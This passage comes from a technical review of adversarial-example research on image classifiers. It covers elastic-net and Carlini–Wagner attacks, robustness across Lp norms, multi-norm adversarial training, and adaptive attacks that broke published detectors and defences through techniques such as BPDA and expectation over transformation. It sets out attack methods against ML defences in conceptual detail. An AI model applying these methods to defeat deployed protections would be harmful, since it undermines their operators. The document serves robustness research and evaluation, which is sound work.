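| 60 | 67.9% (6.4) | 90.0% (6.4) | 89.6% (6.6) |

EAD's best result was 98.6%, and Carlini–Wagner's was 87.4%. The gap was much wider for the hardest target class, where EAD reached 87.0% and Carlini–Wagner only 30.5%. For the easiest class, both reached 100% from κ = 35. The ten-step gradient attacks transferred less than 2% of the time with a random target, but Chen and colleagues had stopped them at the smallest budget that fooled the source network. EAD and Carlini–Wagner did no better at κ = 0.

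The headline figure of nearly 99% is less convincing because the perturbations are large. Papernot and McDaniel noticed that MNIST digits could start to resemble the target class at L2 distances above 5, and EAD's best result has a mean distance of 5.8. The results at κ = 40 are better evidence because all three mean distances are 5.0 or below, and EAD's transfer rate was still 8 to 9 percentage points higher than Carlini–Wagner's.

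It is less clear that the L1 penalty caused this gain. Up to κ = 30, EAD transferred no better than Carlini–Wagner except for a small lead at κ = 10. Its advantage grew as Carlini–Wagner's success rate began to fall. Chen and colleagues suggest that at very high κ the optimiser may fail to find an adversarial example on the source network. EAD may simply have the better optimiser for this task. Carlini–Wagner's tanh function is almost flat near black and white, where most MNIST pixels lie, so the attack may need more than 1,000 steps to make the large changes that a high κ requires. Running EAD with β = 0 would have separated the optimiser's effect from the penalty's, but the transfer test did not include that setting.

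## Does robustness to one kind of perturbation carry over to others?

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST model with PGD to resist any L∞ change of up to 0.3, then held a public competition to attack it within that limit. Sharma and Chen, two of EAD's inventors, attacked it without the limit in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017). They argued that the limit was unrealistic and put attacks designed for other norms at a disadvantage.

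### Attacks outside the L∞ budget

Sharma and Chen computed adversarial examples for 1,000 test digits on three undefended networks at once, then tested them on the defended model, which has the same architecture. The table gives their results for a random target class, with mean distances for the successful examples. For PGD, it shows the smallest budget that gave the highest success rate.

| Attack | Success rate | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
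|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 0.6 | 68.5% | 188 | 8.9 | 0.60 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 10 | 1.1% | 34 | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 30 | 69.4% | 68 | 4.9 | 0.87 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 50 | 92.9% | 117 | 8.0 | 0.99 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 27.4% | 26 | 3.2 | 0.88 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 85.8% | 50 | 5.2 | 0.995 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 98.5% | 93 | 7.7 | 1.00 |

EAD had the highest success rate, but at a mean L2 distance of 7.7, well above the 5 at which digits can start to resemble the target class. The results at κ = 10 are better evidence. EAD succeeded 27.4% of the time at that setting and Carlini–Wagner only 1.1%, but EAD's perturbations were also larger in L2. Linear interpolation between the Carlini–Wagner results at κ = 10 and κ = 30 gives a success rate of about 22% at EAD's L2 distance of 3.2, so EAD's advantage at equal L2 distance is probably small. Its advantage is clearer in the L1 norm,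 where EAD at κ = 30 had smaller perturbations than Carlini–Wagner and succeeded more often.

With a single source network, the best targeted success rates were lower, at 82.7% for EAD, 75.8% for Carlini–Wagner and 41.2% for PGD. Untargeted PGD reached 99.9% with three source networks, but only with a perturbation budget of 0.8, when 0.5 is enough to turn every digit into the same grey square.

### What the attack refutes

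Mądry and colleagues claimed robustness only when no pixel changes by more than 0.3. EAD's largest pixel change was close to 1, so Sharma and Chen's experiment gives no reason to doubt that claim.

Sharma and Chen reply that L∞ is a poor measure of visible change. Turning one pixel from black to white gives an L∞ distance of 1 but is hard to notice, while PGD leaves obvious noise across the whole digit even at 0.3. In their pictures, EAD's examples look much cleaner than PGD's at a similar L∞ distance. That comparison favours EAD because PGD tends to change most pixels by nearly the maximum allowed. Sharma and Chen also judged the pictures themselves, without testing other viewers. But they are still right that a model can resist every L∞ change of up to 0.3 and fail on other changes that people would consider small.

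Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, tested this more directly by setting a budget for each norm and attacking the defended model itself. They used Mądry and colleagues' network design and trained the model on L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. Its accuracy was 90.3% under L∞ attacks, but only 13.6% under L2 attacks with a budget of 2 and 4.2% under L1 attacks with a budget of 10.

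Training with a larger L∞ budget does not solve the problem. When Sharma and Chen raised the training budget from 0.3 to 0.4, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 11.35% on clean digits and from 91.1% to 11.35% under attack. Exactly 11.35% of the MNIST test set are 1s, so the network had probably learned to label every image a 1. Better training might help at 0.4, but from 0.5 upwards the best possible robust accuracy is 11.35%, because an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square.

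### MagNet and L1-based examples

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, found a similar weakness in a defence that does not use adversarial training. MagNet, proposed by Meng and Chen in 2017, relies on autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Because they learn from ordinary images, they tend to reconstruct unusual ones badly. MagNet uses them in two ways:

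- A detector rejects an image that differs too much from its reconstruction. Some versions also reject it if the classifier's probabilities for the image and the reconstruction differ too much.
- A reformer replaces each accepted image with its reconstruction before classification, which can remove small perturbations.

Lu and colleagues attacked the undefended classifier without taking MagNet into account, then tested the resulting images on the same classifier protected by MagNet. Carlini–Wagner examples got past the defence at most 10% of the time on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10, while elastic-net (EAD) examples did so up to 90.2% and 79.8% of the time, respectively.

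EAD did best against MagNet on MNIST at a medium confidence of κ = 15. Lu and colleagues explain that between about κ = 10 and κ = 20, perturbations are becoming too strong for MagNet's reformer to remove but are still too weak for its detector to flag. By contrast, MagNet stopped about 90% or more of the Carlini–Wagner attack's MNIST examples at every κ up to 40.

Strengthening MagNet against the Carlini–Wagner attack did not always help against the elastic-net attack (EAD). Extra detectors reduced EAD's best success rate on MNIST to 55.6%. Larger autoencoders improved the defence against Carlini–Wagner, but EAD's best success rate rose to 94.3% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10.

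The exact figures are uncertain for two reasons. Lu and colleagues could not reproduce the strong results reported for MagNet, so they tested a version they had trained themselves. They also give an L1 distance of 0.43 and an L2 distance of 2.80 for EAD's 90.2% result on MNIST, which can't both be right because a perturbation's L1 norm is never smaller than its L2 norm.

Carlini and Wagner had already broken MagNet in 2017 with an attack that took its autoencoders into account. Lu and colleagues showed that an attacker who didn't know about the defence could break it just by using a different norm.

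### Why L∞ robustness is easy on MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues found that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 (black) or 1 (white), and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If a program rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification, an L∞ perturbation of up to 0.3 can change the rounded value of only that 6%.

Tramèr and colleagues added this rounding step to a normally trained network. Without any adversarial training, the network had an error rate of at most 11.4% under a white-box iterative attack, close to that of Mądry and colleagues' model. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack that does not handle that step carefully can overstate the model's robustness. But the count of grey pixels does not depend on gradients, and it explains why such a simple defence can work.

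A small extension of the threat model made both models much less robust. Tramèr and colleagues rotated each digit by 20° and then ran the iterative attack with the usual budget of 0.3. Rotation alone caused errors on less than 5% of digits, but adding the attack reduced both models' accuracy to 65%. Flipping five random pixels as well reduced it to below 50%.

Adversarial training seems to discover a version of the same trick. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, looked inside an L∞-trained MNIST network and found that its first layer had learned threshold filters:

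z = max(0, α · (x − ε))

Here x is a pixel and α is a positive weight. The output is zero unless the pixel exceeds ε, so an L∞ attacker with budget ε cannot activate the filter from a black pixel. An L1 or L2 attacker can raise a single pixel well above ε, but the slope is zero below that threshold, so the gradient does not lead PGD to raise the pixel.

The network had high accuracy under L1 and L2 versions of PGD, but attacks that used only its output labels broke it. It therefore masks its gradients against attacks in other norms. A tester who ran only gradient attacks could have wrongly concluded that L∞ robustness carries over to L1 and L2.

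### Must robustness to different norms conflict?

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that for some data, a classifier cannot be robust in both L∞ and L1. In their example, each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and there are 10,000 weak features, each a random number with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their sum has a mean of 300 times the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

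An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature and move the sum by 600, which reverses it, but can hardly change the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature but moves the sum by at most 2. The error rates are:

| Classifier uses | No attack | L∞ attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Sum of weak features | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

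Combining the features does not solve the problem. Tramèr and Boneh proved that with these budgets, the average of the two error rates is at least 50% for every classifier, so none does better than giving every input the same label. They also proved a nearly identical conflict between robustness to L∞ changes and robustness to small rotations and shifts.

The conflict seems milder on real images, which are much more complicated. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used budgets of 4/255 for L∞ and about 7.8 for L1. A model trained against L∞ attacks reached 71.0% accuracy under them, and one trained against L1 attacks reached 66.2% under those. Without any conflict, a single model could have kept up to 66.2% accuracy against an attacker free to choose either norm. Their best model kept 61.1%. It also classified all of its training examples correctly under attack, so the shortfall may come partly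 from memorising the training set.

### Training against several norms

Chen and colleagues had made an early attempt at this in the paper that introduced EAD. They computed 9,000 adversarial examples with each of EAD and Carlini–Wagner, using 1,000 MNIST training images, and added them to the training set. Both attacks still succeeded on every image against the retrained networks, but they needed larger perturbations:

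| Examples added to training | L2 distance, Carlini–Wagner | L1 distance, EAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.97 | 14.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.47 | 15.5 |
| EAD | 2.47 | 17.0 |
| Both | 2.51 | 16.8 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that L1 examples complement adversarial training. The evidence for combining L1 examples with Carlini–Wagner L2 examples is weak, because adding both was hardly better than adding EAD examples alone. The added examples were also a fixed set, whereas PGD training computes new ones against the current model at every update.

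Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to extend PGD training to several norms. Both run a separate attack for each norm. The "avg" strategy trains on all the resulting examples, and the "max" strategy trains only on the one with the highest loss. On MNIST, models trained this way against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks learned threshold filters again, and the best had only about 50% accuracy when the tests included gradient-free attacks. Training on a strong multi-step attack can therefore also cause gradient masking.

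Maini and colleagues combined the norms within a single attack, multi steepest descent. At each step, the attack tries one move suited to each norm, projects each result back into that norm's budget, and starts the next step from the result with the highest loss. It can therefore switch norms between steps, whereas the "max" strategy chooses between norms only after each attack has finished.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for budgets of 0.03 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. The last column is union accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack in all three norms.

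| Trained on | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| All three, "max" | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three, "avg" | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

How well robustness carries over depends on the pair of norms. L∞ training protected well against these L2 attacks but poorly against L1 attacks. An L1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change 12 colour values from 0 to 1, and L∞ training never includes changes nearly that large. The model trained on L1 alone did badly even against L1 attacks. It resisted the L1 version of PGD reasonably well but was vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients.

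Compared with L∞ training, multi steepest descent lowered L∞ accuracy by less than 3 points and more than tripled L1 accuracy. On MNIST, its union accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for "max" and 34.9% for "avg". It was also easier to tune. About 40% of its MNIST training runs exceeded 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of the "max" runs exceeded even 40%.

Union accuracy does not measure robustness to attackers who mix perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh tested this by letting the attacker use a fraction of one perturbation budget and the remaining fraction of another. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes lowered their CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing L∞ changes with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, even though these models had trained on both kinds of change separately.

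### Recent results

Models trained to resist attacks in one norm still tend to fail against attacks in others. *Auto-ART* (2026) took ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, and compared their accuracy under L∞ attacks with their accuracy in whichever norm was worst for them. It reports an average drop of 23.5 percentage points, and L∞-trained models were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

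Training for robustness in several norms has improved slowly. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty on correlations between a network's weights to Jiang and Singh's multi-norm method. The table compares union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two sets of budgets, both with an L1 budget of 12.

| Method | L∞ 2/255, L2 0.5 | L∞ 8/255, L2 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, 2019 | 56.4% | 35.6% |
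| Jiang and Singh, 2024 | 59.1% | 37.1% |
| Jiang and Singh with the new penalty, 2026 | 59.9% | 37.5% |

The best result is only 2 to 4 points above the 2019 method's. Maini and colleagues' 47.0% is not directly comparable, because their L∞ budget was close to the larger one here and their L2 budget equalled the smaller one.

Another approach is to let different parts of a network specialise. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, train one model for L1 and another for L∞, then find a curve of weight settings that connects them. Models near each end are strongest in that end's norm, while some in between do better in L2. Zhang and Wang turn several of these models into "experts" within one network and train a router to choose between them for each input. Because an attacker could steer an image to an expert that is weak in the relevant norm, they exclude models with poor accuracy in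 any norm. The network's union accuracy exceeded that of the best earlier method they tested by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

Results for wider sets of perturbations are harder to compare, because many papers report averages. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) trains on Lp attacks and semantic attacks, which alter a meaningful property of the image such as its colours. Average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.5% to about 52%, and six training methods scored within 1 point of each other. *Generalist++* (2025) calls the average of L∞ and L2 accuracy "union". A model with 50% accuracy in one norm and 70% in the other would score 60% by that definition, although at most 50% of images could withstand both attacks.

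Perturbations left out of training are a harder test of a model's robustness. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) proposes a benchmark for this with 23 perturbation types, including attacks in three norms and common image corruptions. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained a spam classifier on a few kinds of altered text message and tested it on others. On unseen alterations from the same families, it came within 2.3 points of a classifier trained on all of them, and sometimes did better. Its robustness was much weaker and less consistent against unseen families, such as changes to how the text is encoded.

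## Why must an attack be adapted to the defence?

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence, based on a study of how that defence works. The elastic-net attack broke MagNet without being adapted to it, but a defence that withstands an unadapted attack may still fail against an adaptive one. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers re-tested dozens of published defences with adaptive attacks and broke nearly all of them.

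### Ten detectors

Some defences try to recognise adversarial examples and reject them, instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They used their L2 attack and considered three kinds of attacker:

- A zero-knowledge attacker fools the classifier without knowing that there is a detector.
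- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design but not its parameters, and practises on a copy trained on different data.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had claimed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker. For example, Metzen and colleagues' detector, which examines a network's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples from FGSM and JSMA. It caught only 81% of those from the Carlini–Wagner attack, while rejecting 28% of ordinary images.

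Other detectors did catch the unadapted attack. Gong and colleagues trained a second network to tell adversarial examples from ordinary images, and on MNIST it caught 98% of the Carlini–Wagner examples. But an attacker with perfect knowledge of the defence fooled the classifier and the detector together every time, and the mean L2 distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

### Putting the detector into the objective

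To attack both networks at once, Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single classifier with an extra class for rejected images. Let Zᵢ be the original classifier's logits and D the detector's output, which is positive when the detector rejects the image. The merged classifier's scores are:

Gᵢ(x) = Zᵢ(x) for each ordinary class i

G_reject(x) = (D(x) + 1) · max over j of Zⱼ(x)

As long as the highest logit is positive, the extra class has the highest score exactly when D is above zero. The attacker can then run the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack on G. Suppose the attack has moved the logits of a cat picture to 2.5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox. The classifier now labels the picture "dog", but if D is 0.2, the extra class scores 3.6 and the margin loss for "dog" is still 0.6, so the attack continues. Once D has fallen to −0.2, the extra class scores 2.4, "dog" has the highest score, and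 the image fools both networks.

Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it is mostly linear, which keeps the slope steady enough for a fixed weight c.

Adapting an attack is less effective when the slope varies too much, as it did with a detector by Feinman and colleagues. The detector runs the classifier 30 times, deleting a different random set of internal units each time, and rejects the image if the predictions disagree too much. It caught 75% of unadapted Carlini–Wagner examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner put its disagreement score into G, the detector still caught 60%. The score depends on probabilities, so its slope varied too widely for any single c to work.

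They then left the score out of the objective. Instead, they fixed several random sets of deleted units, which gave K different copies of the network, and added up the margin loss over all of them:

f′(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

If every copy gives the target class, the predictions agree and the detector accepts the image. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, but it needed larger perturbations. The mean L2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken. Still, a tester who had stopped after the first adaptive attack would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

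Several detectors worked only because of peculiarities of MNIST. One, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, relied on a statistical pattern that came from the border pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST digits. An attacker can leave those pixels alone, and the pattern did not exist on CIFAR-10. Another, by Feinman and colleagues, measures how typical an image's internal features are for its class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples looked more typical than the original images.

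Keeping the parameters secret did not help much either. On MNIST, the limited-knowledge attacker succeeded 98% of the time against a detector by Grosse and colleagues, the same rate as the same transfer attack achieved on an undefended network. The mean L2 distance was 5.3 with the detector and 5.1 without it.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) looks mainly at defences that try to classify adversarial examples correctly. It uses "obfuscated gradients" for a special case of gradient masking, in which the obstacle to gradient-based attacks is built into the defence's design, sometimes by accident, rather than learned, as it is when a network is trained on one-step attacks. The paper describes three kinds of obstacle and how an attacker can overcome each.

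**Shattered gradients** occur when a defence includes a step without a usable slope, such as rounding. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence unchanged to get its output, but replaces the awkward step with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. If the step g changes the image only a little, the substitute can be a function that leaves the image as it is:

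∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Suppose g rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, one pixel is 0.45, and the loss has a slope of 2 with respect to the rounded value. The true gradient with respect to the pixel is zero, because a tiny change to the pixel leaves the rounded value at 0. The substitute gradient is 2, so the attack keeps raising the pixel until it passes 0.5 and the rounded value jumps to 1. Substitute gradients are approximate, so the attack often needs more steps.

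**Stochastic gradients** occur when a defence randomly changes the image or the network each time it runs. A single gradient then reflects only one random draw. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over n draws at every step of the attack:

∇E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

Here tᵢ is the random transformation in draw i. If the slope at some pixel is 3 in half of all draws and −1 in the other half, the gradient from a single draw has the wrong sign at that pixel half the time. An average over ten draws has the wrong sign only about 5% of the time.

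**Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur when a defence runs a long loop of calculations before classifying the image. The gradient is then a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to about 14,000. The attacker can use reparameterisation, which means searching over a different variable to avoid computing a gradient through the loop.

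Defense-GAN, for example, uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image of a digit. The defence searches for the generated image closest to the input and classifies that image instead. An attacker can search over z directly:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

Here ℓ is a loss that is small when the classifier makes an error. Every candidate G(z) is an image the generator can produce, so a perfect version of Defense-GAN would pass it on unchanged.

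### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues applied these remedies to the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that were presented, without a proof, as robust to white-box attacks. They left out ensemble adversarial training because it is presented as robust only to black-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Under each defence's own threat model, the adaptive attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

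| Defence | Type of gradient | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations | Shattered | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | (a detector) | 5% |
| Random deletion of internal units | Stochastic | (one-step attack only) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
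| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | over 95% | 55% |
| PGD training | Not obfuscated | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Not obfuscated | 16% | 15% |

The datasets and budgets differ, so the rows are not comparable. The ImageNet results, for image transformations and for random resizing and padding, come from targeted attacks.

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. An attack using substitute gradients reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The combined model had been trained on a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

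The designers of random resizing and padding dismissed an attack that averages over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and counted it as successful on an image only if the image fooled the defence in all ten random draws. A defence that put the same kind of randomisation in front of an ensemble-trained network had come second in the NIPS 2017 competition.

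Reparameterisation did not break any of the real defences. Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and changes even images that the generator can produce, and these changes spoiled the adversarial examples found by searching over z. Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked it with substitute gradients, which succeeded 45% of the time. Substitute gradients also broke PixelDefend.

Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an image's internal features are spaced relative to those of its nearest neighbours. The designers of a detector based on this measure had tried an adaptive attack that added it to the objective, but the attack failed because the set of nearest neighbours changes as the attack changes the image. A simpler attack by Athalye and colleagues succeeded. It ignored the detector and computed high-confidence adversarial examples on the classifier alone. The detector accepted 97% of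 them, compared with 98% of ordinary images.

The two defences that held up both use adversarial training. Cascade adversarial training resembles the ensemble method. It computes multi-step adversarial examples on a first model, then adds them to the one-step examples used to train a second. Its robustness claim was accurate but modest, since PGD training keeps over 70% accuracy at the same perturbation budget of 0.015.

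### Defences that combine several models

By 2020, the designers of nearly all new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks. But when Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen of these defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), they substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Three of the thirteen classify images by combining several models.

One of these, by Pang and colleagues, trains several networks together, rewarding them for disagreeing about the wrong classes, and adds up their probabilities. It measures disagreement by treating each network's probabilities for the wrong classes as an arrow of length 1 and calculating the volume that the arrows span. With two networks and a picture of a cat, the volume is 1 if one network gives all its remaining probability to "dog" and the other to "fox", and 0 if both give it to "dog". Pang and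 colleagues hoped that a perturbation that pushes one network towards "dog" would not push the others the same way.

Pang and colleagues reported that their defence had 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the design that would mask gradients, but two of the published results looked odd. At a budget of 0.02, the defence scored higher than a strong adversarially trained model (30.4% against 27.8%). Iterative FGSM also tended to reduce accuracy more than PGD, which differs only in starting at a random point instead of the original image.

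The original tests had used only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget ε, so a pixel could move by at most ε in total. That is just enough to get from its original value to the edge of the budget. If a random start puts the pixel at −0.5ε, it can get no further than +0.5ε. This may be why the random start made the attack weaker.

Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack one change at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy |
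|---|---|
| Original evaluation, ten steps | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack repeated | 0% |

The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original and follows the boundary between classes towards the original. It can therefore succeed where PGD, which starts close to the original, gets stuck. Pang and colleagues had tested many attacks, but several were close variants of PGD that ran for the same small number of steps. Adapting the attack to this defence mostly meant tuning it until more steps no longer helped.

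Attacking another of the three defences, by Verma and Swami, required a change to the loss. Each of its networks answers a yes-or-no question about the image, and the defence picks the class whose pattern of answers fits best. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy against attacks with a budget of 0.031. Their code put the outputs through a sigmoid function, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm, which made the gradient numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and used the Carlini–Wagner margin loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts each, reduced it to below 5%.

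The last of the three, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among networks that store numbers at different precisions. Running PGD on the average of the networks' probabilities reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%. Philippon and Gagné (2023) later reported, in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, that most defences of this kind remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They found that redesigned codeword ensembles were more robust than ordinary ensembles, and adversarial training improved them further.

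An adaptive attack can also fail because its objective does not match its goal. A defence by Yin and colleagues gives each class its own detector and picks the class with the highest score. Its designers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 4 and the best wrong class scores 2. Raising both by 3 increases the attack's objective from 2 to 5, but the defence still picks the correct class, which now scores 7. Tramèr and colleagues instead increased the lead of one wrong class, and repeated this for every wrong class. Their attack reduced accuracy to 37%, compared with 55% in the designers' own test.

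### Ensemble everything everywhere

A more recent defence looked unusually convincing. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, combine several predictions from inside a single network. The network receives noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, and small classifiers make predictions from several of its layers. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions:

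1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores.
2. For each class, subtract the highest remaining score that any layer gives it.
3. Give each class its third-highest score across the layers.

The rule prevents one fooled layer from deciding the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with AutoAttack, including its setting for randomised models. Attacks with no size limit also produced images that looked like the target class, as they often do with robust models.

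In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its released code and found signs of severe gradient masking. Plots of the loss around an image were full of sharp spikes, mostly caused by the defence's randomness. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that retrains the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack passed this test only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to show that a defence is robust.

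They then built a stronger attack in stages, using 100 test images and a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Margin loss, more steps and more averaging | 11.3% | 13.8% |

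The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average, computing the perturbations on that version, and transferring them to the full defence. CrossMax probably made the gradient unreliable, because it takes each class's final score from a single layer, and a small change to the image can switch which layer that is. Zhang and colleagues did not test the larger and adversarially trained versions of the defence because those models were not public.

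The attack also contained an error in the first version of the re-evaluation, where each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that some changes reached 160/255, 20 times the budget. Fort adds that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" when the attack stays within the limit. In the corrected results in the table, the defence's robust accuracy is above zero but far below the roughly 50% that PGD training achieves on CIFAR-10. To prevent such errors, Zhang and colleagues now save the finished adversarial examples and evaluate them with a separate program.

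### Warning signs of a faulty test

Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist for testers in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Many of its items are simple comparisons that can show that an attack is weak without requiring a stronger one. The table pairs some of them with examples.

| Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|
| A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy in its designers' white-box test but 67% against transferred examples |
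| A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one | A random step and one gradient step beat two gradient steps on the adversarially trained Inception v3 |
| More steps keep lowering the accuracy | Pang and colleagues' defence fell from 20% to 10% between 50 and 250 steps |
| Accuracy stays above chance with a huge budget | Verma and Swami reported nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image grey |
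| An attack without a size limit sometimes fails | The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the strongest version of Defense-GAN less than 5% of the time |

Two further signs are that a larger budget does not increase the success rate, and that random sampling finds adversarial examples the gradient attack missed. An adaptive attack should also be more effective than one that ignores the defence.

When one of these signs appears, the tester can simplify the defence until the attack works. If the defence is random, the tester can fix the random choices, check that the attack succeeds, and then gradually restore the randomness. If it has several parts, the tester can remove them one at a time. A new attack should also succeed on models known to be weak.

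Carlini and colleagues warn against judging a defence by whether it satisfies the checklist, because a weak defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences, including PGD training, do not satisfy them all. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still cites the checklist's advice as the reason for using AutoAttack, which has fixed settings and checks its own convergence.

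### Are adaptive attacks too much work?

Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and two testers may get different results for the same defence. A lazy tester can make a weak defence look strong. Using the same standard attack on every defence makes results easier to compare and reproduce.

No fixed attack can show whether a new kind of defence works. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack's inventors had tested it on four of the thirteen defences. On two of those it only partly succeeded, while the adaptive attacks broke both completely. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to many detectors. A standard attack is therefore useful for comparing similar models, such as two adversarially trained networks, but surviving one is weak evidence that a defence with an unfamiliar mechanism works.

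Adapting an attack may also take less work than it seems. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried. Much of the work in earlier studies came from missing code. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them, and seven of the ten detectors from 2017 had no public code. By 2020, the code for all thirteen defences was available, at least on request.

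### Can AI agents do the work?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They had fixed programs in mind, but an AI agent can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents do this. It contains 51 implementations of published defences. Another 24 come from a self-study course and have been rewritten to be easy to analyse.

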